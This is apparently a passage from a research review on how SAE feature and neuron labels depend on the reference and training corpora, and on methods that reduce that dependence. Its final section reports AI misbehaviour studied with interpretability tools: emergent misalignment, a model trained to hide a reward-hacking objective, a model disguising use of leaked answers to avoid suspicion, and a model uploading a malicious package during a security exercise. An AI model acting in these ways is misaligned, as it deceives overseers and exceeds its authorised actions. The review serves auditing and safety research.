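Nobody knows the correct label for most SAE features, so a changed label could be an improvement or a mistake. In *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023), Singh, Hsu and colleagues avoided this problem by building units whose correct labels they knew. Their method, Summarize and Score (SASC), works on anything that turns text into a number, including a neuron or a small region of a brain scan.

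SASC searches a reference corpus for the short phrases that most activate the unit, and a language model summarises them as a label. The language model then writes new text to fit the label. SASC scores the label by how much more this text activates the unit than unrelated text does, in standard deviations.

Atkinson and Feucht describe how the researchers built the test units. Each had a key phrase, such as one about mathematics or sarcasm, and its activation was higher the closer a text's meaning was to that phrase. The researchers built 54 such units and counted how often each method recovered the right label:

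| Condition | SASC | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 75% |
| Restricted reference corpus | 67% | 54% |
| Noise added to the activations | 68% | 46% |

With the restricted corpus, SASC's correct labels fell from about 48 to 36. The units were the same, so the corpus caused the drop. The simpler method, which summarises phrases differently, lost just as much, which suggests that a better explainer can't make up for examples missing from the corpus. Noise had about the same effect on SASC as the restricted corpus.

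These figures may be optimistic. As Atkinson and Feucht point out, the reference corpus came from the same dataset as the key phrases, so it was likely to contain suitable examples even after the researchers restricted it. The test units also responded to one concept each, which makes them easier to label than many real units.

### Features that never fire

Some features never fire on a given corpus, as Paulo and colleagues found with their autoencoder of about 131,000 features. Their full counts, based on 10 million tokens, show that the length of the texts matters too:

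| Corpus | Length of each text | Never fired | Fired 200 times or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | 5% | Not given |
| The Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |

In a layer with 131,000 features, 15% is nearly 20,000 features without examples, most of them because the texts were short. The autoencoder was trained on texts of 1,024 tokens, and using that length with the same corpus cut the share of features without examples from 15% to 5%. Switching to the Pile had a larger effect, even with short texts.

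An autoencoder with about 16,000 features had fewer rare features, with only about 10% firing fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders learn more features specific to their training corpus. If so, the choice of reference corpus should matter more for larger autoencoders.

Features that did fire were about equally easy to label with either corpus. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 with the Pile. But medians could hide the same reshuffling that van der Ben and colleagues found, and Paulo and colleagues don't report whether individual features kept their labels.

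In van der Ben and colleagues' study, features that fired often in one corpus usually fired often in the others. Of the 143 Pythia features with at least ten examples in the Pile, 121 had at least ten in all four corpora. For Apertus, the count was 128 of 130. Corpora seem to differ mainly in which rare features they activate.

A feature that fires 200 times in 10 million tokens would fire only about six times in a sample of 320,000. Labeling rare features therefore requires a large reference corpus, preferably one similar to the training corpus.

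### The autoencoder's own training data

The training corpus determines which features are available to label. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model, one using the Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

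The researchers looked for features related to refusal, since chatbots learn to turn down harmful requests. They could compare these features with a "refusal direction" that earlier work had computed by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. That work also found that removing this direction makes the model stop refusing.

A single feature from the chat autoencoder approximated the refusal direction better than a combination of 32 features from the Pile autoencoder. The researchers then searched the same 4 million tokens of chat text for the top examples of both autoencoders' features. The reference corpus was therefore the same, and only the training corpus differed. These are the three most important features from each:

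| Chat autoencoder | Pile autoencoder |
|---|---|
| End of a harmful request | Often the end of the chatbot's answer |
| End of a harmful request, often a sexual one | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| End of a harmless request | End of a harmless request |

The Pile autoencoder had one feature related to harm, but it often fired on words like "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared in the request. Removing it stopped refusals less effectively than removing the chat autoencoder's best refusal feature, which worked slightly better than removing the refusal direction.

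Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare. An autoencoder has a limited number of features, so it may not learn one for a rare concept. If it has no feature for the end of a harmful request, no choice of reference corpus could produce that label.

The effect was specific to the task. Each autoencoder was better at reconstructing activations on the kind of text it had learned from, but the differences were modest:

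| Training corpus | Variation explained on chat text | Variation explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81% | 74% |
| Pile | 75% | 81% |

The study covered one small model and one concept. The researchers also trained only one autoencoder per corpus for the chat model, so chance differences between training runs could have contributed. But the base model, the version of Qwen without chat training, gave a consistent result. An autoencoder trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this concept, the training corpus mattered more than the version of the model.

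### Different features from the same data

An autoencoder's features also depend on its seed, which sets the random values that training starts from. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. Each feature in one autoencoder was paired with a feature in the other, and the pair counted as a match if the cosine similarity of the two features' directions was at least 0.7.

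They suspected that features are less stable when the autoencoder's training corpus is unlike the language model's own training data. They therefore had each language model generate a training corpus without a prompt, and compared it with the Pile and with FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The table shows the share of features with a match.

| Model | Pile | FineWeb | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
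| GPT-2 | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 9% | 9% |

The model's own text did no better than web text, but it did better than collections of instructions, which were unfamiliar to the Pythia models in that test. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of features matched with the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% with the three instruction collections. For Pythia 1.4B, however, two of the three instruction collections did as well as the model's own text.

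The random seed mattered far more than the choice between these web collections. For Llama 3.1 8B, about nine in ten features had no close match in a second autoencoder trained on the same text with a different seed. Someone who repeats the training with a new seed may therefore not find the feature that a label describes.

The unmatched features may be the less important ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction. Groups of these features also cover much the same directions in each run, so the autoencoders may be dividing up the same information in different ways.

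Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether more training data makes features more repeatable. They trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B on 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with ones trained on 500 million. They used a stricter criterion than Cho and colleagues did, because they also compared the weights that determine when a feature fires.

| Training tokens | Matched features, BatchTopK | Matched features, ReLU |
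|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK and ReLU autoencoders, which differ in how they keep most features inactive, both learned more of the same features with more data. At 25 million tokens, their reconstructions were already close to those of the 500-million-token versions, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are repeatable. Automatic label scores didn't show repeatability either, since they sometimes fell as the amount of data rose.

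When Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on a varied set of activations instead of a random one, label scores were higher in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction generally got worse. The varied set contained more unusually large activations, so it was less representative of ordinary text. A change in training data can therefore raise the average label score while making the autoencoder a less accurate account of the model.

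A feature's closest counterpart can have a very different label. In one example, a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, was matched with one for mathematical expressions, code and lists. The cosine similarity between their directions was moderate, between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both labels described comparative adjectives and adverbs, often followed by "than".

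## Which methods make labels depend less on the corpus?

Researchers can make a label depend less on one corpus by testing it on inputs from another corpus or on inputs generated by a model. They can also give a unit several labels, describe its effect on the model's output, or have people review the evidence. Each method catches some errors, but none entirely removes the influence of the corpus. Much of the evidence on these methods comes from image models, so it may not apply to language models.

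### Comparing several corpora

Searching several corpora is the most direct response to the BERT result, because other corpora revealed patterns that the top Quora sentences didn't show. Only two of the 16 labelling studies in Feldhus and Kopf's table list more than one source of text, although some single sources, such as the Pile, are themselves mixtures.

Keeping a separate list of top examples for each corpus is better than merging the lists, because one corpus can fill all the top places in a merged list. With separate lists, researchers can also score each label on texts from the other corpora. A label that fits only its own corpus will fail this test, even if its original score was high.

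van der Ben and colleagues propose a test for the scores, called the Stability Check. A researcher picks one part of the procedure to vary, such as the corpus or the explainer, then labels and scores the same features several times. Two numbers decide whether the scores pass:

- The intraclass correlation (ICC) should be at least 0.5.
- The lists of highest-scoring features from different runs should overlap at least twice as much as chance would produce.

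The overlap between two lists A and B is the number of features in both, divided by the number in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The researchers recommend varying the draw of examples by default, because this is the cheapest part to repeat and often the least stable.

The ICC threshold is hard to meet. In their own experiments, none of the four scores reached it on either model when the corpus or the draw changed. The overlap threshold is much easier to meet. With 190 features and lists of ten, two lists that share one feature overlap nearly twice as much as expected by chance, and two that share two features overlap nearly four times as much. A study could therefore pass with lists that differ in eight of their ten features.

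Both numbers describe a whole set of features, so they can't show whether any one label is right. A label can also be stable but wrong. For example, the feature that responds to "coff" would be labelled "coffee" on every draw from a corpus that never mentions coffins. The researchers present passing as a minimum condition for comparing studies, not as proof that the scores are valid.

They also propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five items:

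- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them, such as ten from the top 100
- the number of draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

The checklist omits the length of the excerpts and the model that scores the labels, although both affect the scores. Reporting these details lets readers judge where a label might not apply, but it doesn't make the label less dependent on its corpus.

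### Testing labels on new inputs

Generated inputs can include cases that are rare or missing in a corpus. An early system that used them was MAIA (2024), an agent that runs its own experiments on image models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a language model that can also read images starts with the dataset images that most activate a unit and forms a hypothesis. It then generates new images or edits existing ones, observes the unit's activations, and uses the results to plan another experiment. For example, it could remove a dog from a picture to see whether the unit still activates.

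In tests on artificial neurons whose correct labels were known, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people who had the same tools. MAIA's initial hypotheses still come from a dataset, but its later experiments can go beyond that dataset.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, turned this kind of test into a fixed procedure for image classifiers:

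1. Keep only neurons whose strongest activations are far above their typical ones, and collect the 20 images that activate each neuron most.
2. Crop each image to the region that activates the neuron, group similar crops, and choose the two best-matching concepts for each group from a fixed list.
3. Have an image generator draw each concept, and measure the activation rate, which is the share of the new images that strongly activate the neuron.

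For one neuron, the second step produced the labels "small round beards", with an activation rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", with a rate of 0.98, so the beard label was probably a mistake. In the second-to-last layer of the ResNet-50 classifier, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method.

This comparison favors the new method, which discards labels that fail the test and is then scored on the same test. In the classifier's final layer, each neuron stands for a known category, so the researchers could compare labels with the right answers. The average similarity there was 0.455 for the best version of the new method and 0.454 for the best version of the earlier one. A high activation rate also shows only that a label has good precision, not whether other things activate the neuron too.

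Generated text can also leave errors in a label undetected. In EleutherAI's "stop" example, a label that is too broad passes if the model writes only "don't stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, but it would also pass, and the test would not show that the feature fires after "won't" too.

A failed test can be just as hard to interpret. EleutherAI had a language model write ten sentences for each of 300 labels of GPT-2 features, and for many labels, none of the sentences activated the feature. Either those labels left out important context or the model wrote poor examples. Checking the sentences by hand, as Tian and colleagues did in their study of SAE features, helps to tell which.

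Testing a label on near misses, meaning text that almost fits it, is stricter. EleutherAI suggested creating near misses by replacing the activating word with a synonym, or by keeping the word and changing its context. It also suggested asking a model to write them, but found in 2024 that models did this unreliably.

Researchers can also find near misses in a corpus by looking at similar SAE features, meaning those whose directions have a high cosine similarity. Text that activates a similar feature but not the labelled one is a useful negative example. Suppose an overly broad label fits 1% of random texts and half of the texts that activate a similar feature, but none of these texts activates the labelled feature. Five random texts then have a 5% chance of exposing the error, while five texts that activate the similar feature have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵).

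These hard negatives address the weakness of random sampling, but they depend on the corpus as much as the activating texts do. EleutherAI's early version also had a problem with features that occur together, because a text that activates the similar feature may also activate the labelled one, and then it isn't a negative example.

### Giving a unit several labels

One label can't cover a polysemantic unit well, so *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each unit five labels. The method ranks texts from C4 by the unit's average activation, takes 1,000 texts spread evenly across the top 1%, and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then labels each group from its 20 most activating texts.

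This reduces the risk that all the top-activating examples show the same concept. OpenAI's project had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but Kopf and colleagues' labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

To score a label, the researchers had a language model write texts that fit it, then estimated the chance that such a text activates the unit more strongly than a control text does. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For GPT-2 XL, they compared their labels with OpenAI's. For the other models, the comparison was with output-centric labels, which also use a unit's effects on the output.

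| Units | Best of five labels | Average of five labels | Earlier method, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five labels has an unfair advantage over a single label because it gets five chances. When GPT-2 XL neurons were given five labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of the five still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single label. It is fairer to compare that 0.65 with the 0.85 scored by the best of a neuron's own five labels. The difference shows that at least one of the five usually contains real information about the neuron. The average label was no better than a label from the earlier methods.

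The method helped little with SAE features. These features may be less likely than neurons to need several labels. Selecting the top 1% of texts may also work poorly for them, because if a feature fires in only one text in 1,000, about 90% of the selected texts don't activate it.

*NeuronScope* (2026) also produces several labels per neuron, using high-activation texts from web pages and chatbot conversations. GPT-4o drafts long explanations and splits them into statements with one condition each. A clustering algorithm then groups the statements by meaning. GPT-4o rewrites a representative statement from each group up to five times, keeping versions that better predict the neuron's activations on new text.

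Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B received about five labels on average, and those in two smaller models received two or three. Rewriting raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10. This gain is relative to the same method without rewriting, so it doesn't show that several labels are better than one.

Some of the labels for a neuron are versions of the same idea. For one neuron, an earlier method had produced a single label, US cities that have universities. The new labels were the word "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world and in any language. These could be three guesses about how broad one concept is, and only testing them on new text could show which is right.

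A concept can also be lost between the draft explanations and the final labels. One draft explanation for another neuron was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the neuron's six final labels mentions calculation.

Both methods find only concepts that appear in the texts they start with. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on the corpus and may miss patterns that are rare or absent in it. *NeuronScope* says that its results may depend on how varied the texts are.

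### Describing what a unit does

Another approach is to label a unit by its effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small research model, that activated on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern. The tokens it made more likely had a much clearer pattern, and included "her", "she" and "herself". Given this list, the explainer labelled the feature as relating to female pronouns.

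For a feature with direction d, the list comes from the model's weights. Let x be the list of numbers at the end of the model, and let U be the matrix that turns x into a score for each possible next token. If the feature adds a·d to x, the scores become

U(x + a·d) = Ux + a·Ud

The change a·Ud doesn't depend on x, so the same tokens gain in every text. This is the main reason to expect descriptions of effects to depend less on the corpus. But the formula leaves out the layers between the feature and the output, and a final rescaling step. Both can make the effect vary from text to text, especially for features in early layers.

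Gur-Arieh and colleagues introduced output-centric descriptions in 2025. Their methods include VocabProj, which uses the model's weights to find the tokens a feature promotes, and TokenChange, which amplifies a feature and records which tokens' scores change most. In Kopf and colleagues' comparison, a version that combines several kinds of evidence scored 0.58 on Gemma features, slightly more than the best of five input-based labels, but the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty.

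Intervention scoring, described earlier, tests whether a label fits the changes that a feature makes to generated text. It still needs prompts, and a feature may change the text generated from some kinds of prompts but not others.

#### Steering with an empty image

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, labeled features without using any examples. They gave a blank white image to models that combine an image network with a language model, added one SAE feature's direction to the image network's activations, and prompted the language model to describe the image. They used its answer as the label.

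The labels were tested by generating images from them and estimating the chance that a generated image activated the feature more strongly than a random real image.

| Evidence for the label | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with a blank image | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Top-activating images with heatmaps | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Top-activating images and steering | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Steering alone gave worse results than using top-activating examples, but combining the two gave the best results. Steering also helped correct errors caused by things appearing together in a dataset. For example, one feature's top images showed birds on branches, so the usual method described a bird on a branch, but steering produced a label about the branches alone.

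The researchers examined the 300 features where labels from steering and labels from top images differed most in how well they matched the active parts of images. For more than 40% of these features, steering gave a label about the background, while top images with heatmaps gave one about an animal. This share fell to 6–8% when the researchers hid the inactive parts of the images, so hiding irrelevant context may prevent many such errors without steering. Because the 300 features were chosen for their large differences, these figures don't show how common the errors are among all features.

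#### Changes in reconstructed images

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026) compared several kinds of evidence directly. They strengthened or weakened a feature in an image model and reconstructed the image to show what changed. They then gave a language model some evidence about the feature and had it predict which of two similar images activated the feature more. Random guesses would be right half the time.

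| Evidence | Accuracy on bird photographs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written label | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top-activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

These results are for one of two image models. Across both models and four datasets, adding low-activation images to the top images raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Adding reconstructions instead, which show what the feature changes, had an effect of between −3.3 and +2.8 points. The low-activation images were therefore more useful, and they require much less computation.

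The written labels were less useful than the top images they were based on. Some information is lost when a model puts a pattern into words, and improving the corpus would not prevent that loss.

#### Do effects carry over to other corpora?

None of these experiments shows that labels based on effects carry over to another corpus better than labels based on top examples. To test this, researchers would need to label the same units from effects measured in two corpora and check whether those labels change less than labels based on top examples. Ferrando and colleagues trained their autoencoders on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet and generated images. Their method doesn't need a reference corpus, but the features still depend on the training corpus.

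Large effects can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) ranked features by how much worse a model's predictions became without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no close match in an autoencoder trained from a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The cause is a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variation in a layer along a single direction. Each autoencoder rebuilds this direction from a different group of features, and the parts that point elsewhere cancel out. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, even if the feature has no distinct meaning. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the training data, the share of top features with a match rose from between 4% and 40% to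 between 73% and nearly 100% in the affected models.

An effect-based label describes what a feature promotes in the model's output, rather than when the feature fires. For example, a feature that makes "she" more likely may fire on names, job titles or punctuation. The label is useful to someone who wants to change the model's output, but monitoring the model's inputs requires knowing when the feature fires.

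### Translating activations into text

Some methods have a language model describe activations directly. Ferrando and colleagues report that early versions gave a model an activation and asked for a description, while recent ones train a model for the task.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) use no list of examples. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Each description applies to the state of the model being studied at a particular token, not to one unit across all texts. This keeps one concept from crowding another out of the top examples, but the method doesn't produce a lasting label for a unit.

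The corpus still matters because the two models learn from activations on some body of text, and they may describe unfamiliar material less well than familiar material. Measuring the reconstruction error on new text would reveal some failures. But a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the descriptions are accurate, since two models trained together could learn to use a phrase in a way a reader wouldn't expect.

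It remains unclear how accurate the descriptions are on unfamiliar inputs. Karne's Serbian sentences would make a useful test, because the same sentence in two alphabets should produce much the same description. Researchers could also insert false or unusual statements into a text and check whether the descriptions reflect the text or what is common in the training data.

### Having people review the evidence

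In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps experts check labels, and tried it on all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the tool shows 20 activating examples from four levels of activation, labels from three explainers, and three scores for each label. Experts decide whether the labels are good and, if not, whether the fault lies with the explainer or the feature.

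Comparing features side by side revealed problems with their labels. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label seemed correct when the expert looked at it alone.

Three experts each spent about two hours on the task and assigned final categories to 85 to 106 features by hand. A simple classifier then extended each expert's judgments to the remaining features. The researchers compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one author had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. They used macro-F1, the average F1 across the categories.

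| Source of the judgments | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts, with the classifier | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's hand-labelled features only | 0.60–0.65 |

Combining experts improved the results mainly because human judgments replaced the classifier's labels. On the features they labelled by hand, single experts did about as well as the group of three. The classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29, so careful examination of a few features is hard to extend to thousands.

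The experts identified 67% to 87% of the features with no clear pattern, while automatic scoring identified 10% and marked 58% as well explained. But the reference set came from the same evidence that the experts saw, so it isn't an independent standard.

The order in which people see the evidence also matters. One expert read a summary of the machine-written labels before the examples, and later changed three judgments to match that summary. The two who looked at the examples first didn't do this. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the evidence before any suggested label.

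Human review does little to reduce how much labels depend on the corpus, because all three experts saw the same examples from Neuronpedia. They could notice a vague or incorrect label, but not a concept that was missing from the examples. One expert asked for a way to enter new text and see whether a feature activates, which would address this limitation.

### A procedure for labelling one unit

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step responds to a failure that researchers have observed.

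1. Search a large corpus that resembles the autoencoder's training text, and use texts of the same length. In Paulo and colleagues' study, longer texts alone left far fewer features without examples. For a neuron, start with a broad mixture of texts.

2. Search at least one other corpus, preferably the kind of text on which people will use the label. Keep the lists separate. Neuron 221 looked simple until researchers searched a second corpus.

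3. Before reading any existing label, compare examples from several activation levels with similar texts that don't activate the unit, and write down a guess. Low-activation images improved predictions in all of Gu and colleagues' comparisons, and reading labels too early influenced one of Kim and colleagues' experts.

4. Write a label for each corpus and score it on the other one. Otherwise, unrelated labels can all score fairly well, as they did for one of van der Ben and colleagues' features.

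5. Write about 20 texts that fit the label, using varied wording and styles, and about 20 near misses. Include words with similar spellings and words that often appear nearby. A test of this kind exposed the "coffee" feature's response to "coffin". Check every token, since a unit may fire in the middle of a sentence and be silent at the end.

6. Find out which tokens the unit makes more likely, then change its activation in texts from each corpus. This can explain a unit with no clear input pattern, such as the pronoun feature. It is essential for anyone who plans to edit the model, because labels based on inputs were little better than chance at finding neurons that affect most tasks.

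7. Record the label with its recall and precision in each corpus, the activation threshold, and the items on the reporting checklist. Add the excerpt length and the scorer. If no label passes, record that instead. In the *DECODE* sessions, the final results put more than 40% of features in the category for units with no coherent pattern.

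## What can such labels show about why a model misbehaved?

Labels can help an investigator decide which explanations of a model's misbehaviour are worth testing, but they can't show that the concept named in a label caused the behaviour. In the best-documented cases, researchers needed experiments, training data or the model's written reasoning to support a causal claim.

### From active features to an explanation

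Suppose an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, deletes a log file and doesn't mention it. An investigator can run the transcript through the model again, record which SAE features fire around the deletion, and look up their labels. If two of the labels are "concealment" and "avoiding detection", the investigator would probably conclude that the model was hiding something.

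Labels usually come from general web text, so conclusions drawn from them about misbehaviour recorded in an agent's log are weaker than they look. A feature might get the label "concealment" from crime stories and also fire whenever code deletes a temporary file. Features can also fail to fire when their concept appears in unfamiliar text, as some did in Serbian.

Occasional false alarms also add up over a long transcript. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features with alarming labels, and each fires on one harmless token in 100,000. A harmless transcript of 10,000 tokens would contain about 100 of these firings (1,000 × 10,000 / 100,000). An investigator needs counts from similar transcripts without the misbehaviour to know whether 100 is unusually high.

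### OpenAI's toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied models that had been fine-tuned, which means trained further on a small, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

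The researchers looked for the cause in four steps:

1. They measured the average activation of 2.1 million SAE features on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 candidates whose activation had risen.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate by adding the feature's direction to the activations at every token. They kept the ten features that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent.
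3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction, which reduced the misalignment.
4. They labelled the ten features, using both their own reading of the top examples and labels written by a language model.

The labels therefore came after steering had shown that the features affected the behaviour. The strongest feature got the label "toxic persona". The web texts that activated it most were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. It also activated strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a persona.

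The autoencoder had learned its features from part of GPT-4o's pre-training data, but the examples for the labels came from two other corpora: WebText, a collection of web pages, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chatbot conversations. For three related features, the two corpora gave different examples:

| Feature | Top web texts | Top chat texts |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic advice | Long passages of sarcastic bad advice | Instructions to be a sarcastic assistant |
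| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in third-person reported speech | Instructions to be a sarcastic assistant |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic quotes from fictional characters | Instructions to be a sarcastic assistant |

An explainer that saw only chat text would probably have given all three features the same label. With web text alone, nobody would have known that the features respond to instructions, which matters for explaining a chatbot's behaviour. The examples from both corpora share a theme, unlike those for neuron 221 in BERT, and this makes the labels more believable.

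The study also shows that skipping the steering would have been misleading. The researchers ranked features by how much their activation rose, and the toxic persona feature came tenth. None of the nine features above it was among the ten that best controlled misalignment, but those ten did include a feature ranked 573rd, labelled "first person narrative". Another of the ten was labelled "misc. fiction/narration", which an investigator looking for suspicious names would have passed over.

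Steering also made the labels more specific. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal actions more often but did not increase factual errors. Steering with the sarcasm and satire feature could cause factual errors.

Some evidence also came from outside the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for bad answers and found the same kind of misalignment. Its reasoning sometimes included references to adopting a "bad boy" persona. This fits the researchers' explanation that models learn many personas in pre-training, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas likely to give them.

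The toxic persona feature also served as a warning sign. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Such a warning depends on the feature's record of separating aligned from misaligned models, so it would work just as well if the feature had a number instead of a label.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to nearly normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pre-training corpus for likely sources of these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This links the features to text a model could have learned from,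 though the search could only return the kinds of document in that corpus.

### Audits where someone knows the answer

In most investigations, nobody knows the true cause of the misbehavior, so it is hard to tell whether a convincing explanation is right. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) avoided this problem by deliberately giving a model a hidden objective. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025), the model learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so.

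Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained, and three of them found the objective. Their techniques included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The result shows that SAEs can be part of a successful investigation, but not how much a team could have learned from feature labels alone.

Neuron labels can also help find hidden behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their top-activating passages, their machine-written descriptions and what they add to the model's output. They compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions, and the results helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced.

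The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So a label can be a good way to find a useful unit, even when a purpose-built detector would be more accurate.

### Feature names in system cards

Some system cards, the reports AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks, now use evidence from inside the model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises two episodes from the 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In one, features for backdoors, malware and strategic manipulation were active.

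In the other episode, the model had accidentally seen the answers to its task. It submitted a leaked value but widened its margin of error so that the answer would look less suspicious. Features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and rationalising theft were active.

Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in sentences. Its output included "cleanup to avoid detection" for the first episode and described cheating with plausible deniability for the second. Because the two tools agree, a single bad label is less likely to explain the result. But both tools read the same model's activations, and both could be responding to words in the transcript about leaked answers and suspicion. The model's behavior may be the strongest evidence of concealment in the second episode, because a model giving an honest estimate would not need to choose a margin of error for appearances.

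The features add a possible motive, and the source of their labels matters most here. A label such as "strategic manipulation" could be based on examples from fiction or political news and still describe an agent's log correctly, but someone would have to test it on logs. Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals, and it did not see either behaviour in the final version.

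According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic ran an experiment, described in the model's system card, to find out whether this suspicion was keeping the model well behaved.

The researchers found directions for the suspicion by comparing texts rather than using top-activating examples. One direction was the difference in activations between "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from such directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Steering along random directions had neither effect, which suggests that the misbehaviour was not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

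Most settings produced rates between 0% and 5%, and none exceeded the previous model's rate of about 11%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour, but not that the model was secretly much worse than its predecessor.

### An accurate description can still miss the cause

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that its environment was a simulation.

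One question was whether the model really believed this. The main internal tools were natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words, and the template lens. The lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a text corpus, so its readings also depend on that corpus.

In 234 of its actions, the model explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of these cases (19%), the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Interpreting this figure also requires knowing how often the tool gives the same description in an environment that really is simulated. With the lens, signs of uncertainty appeared at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

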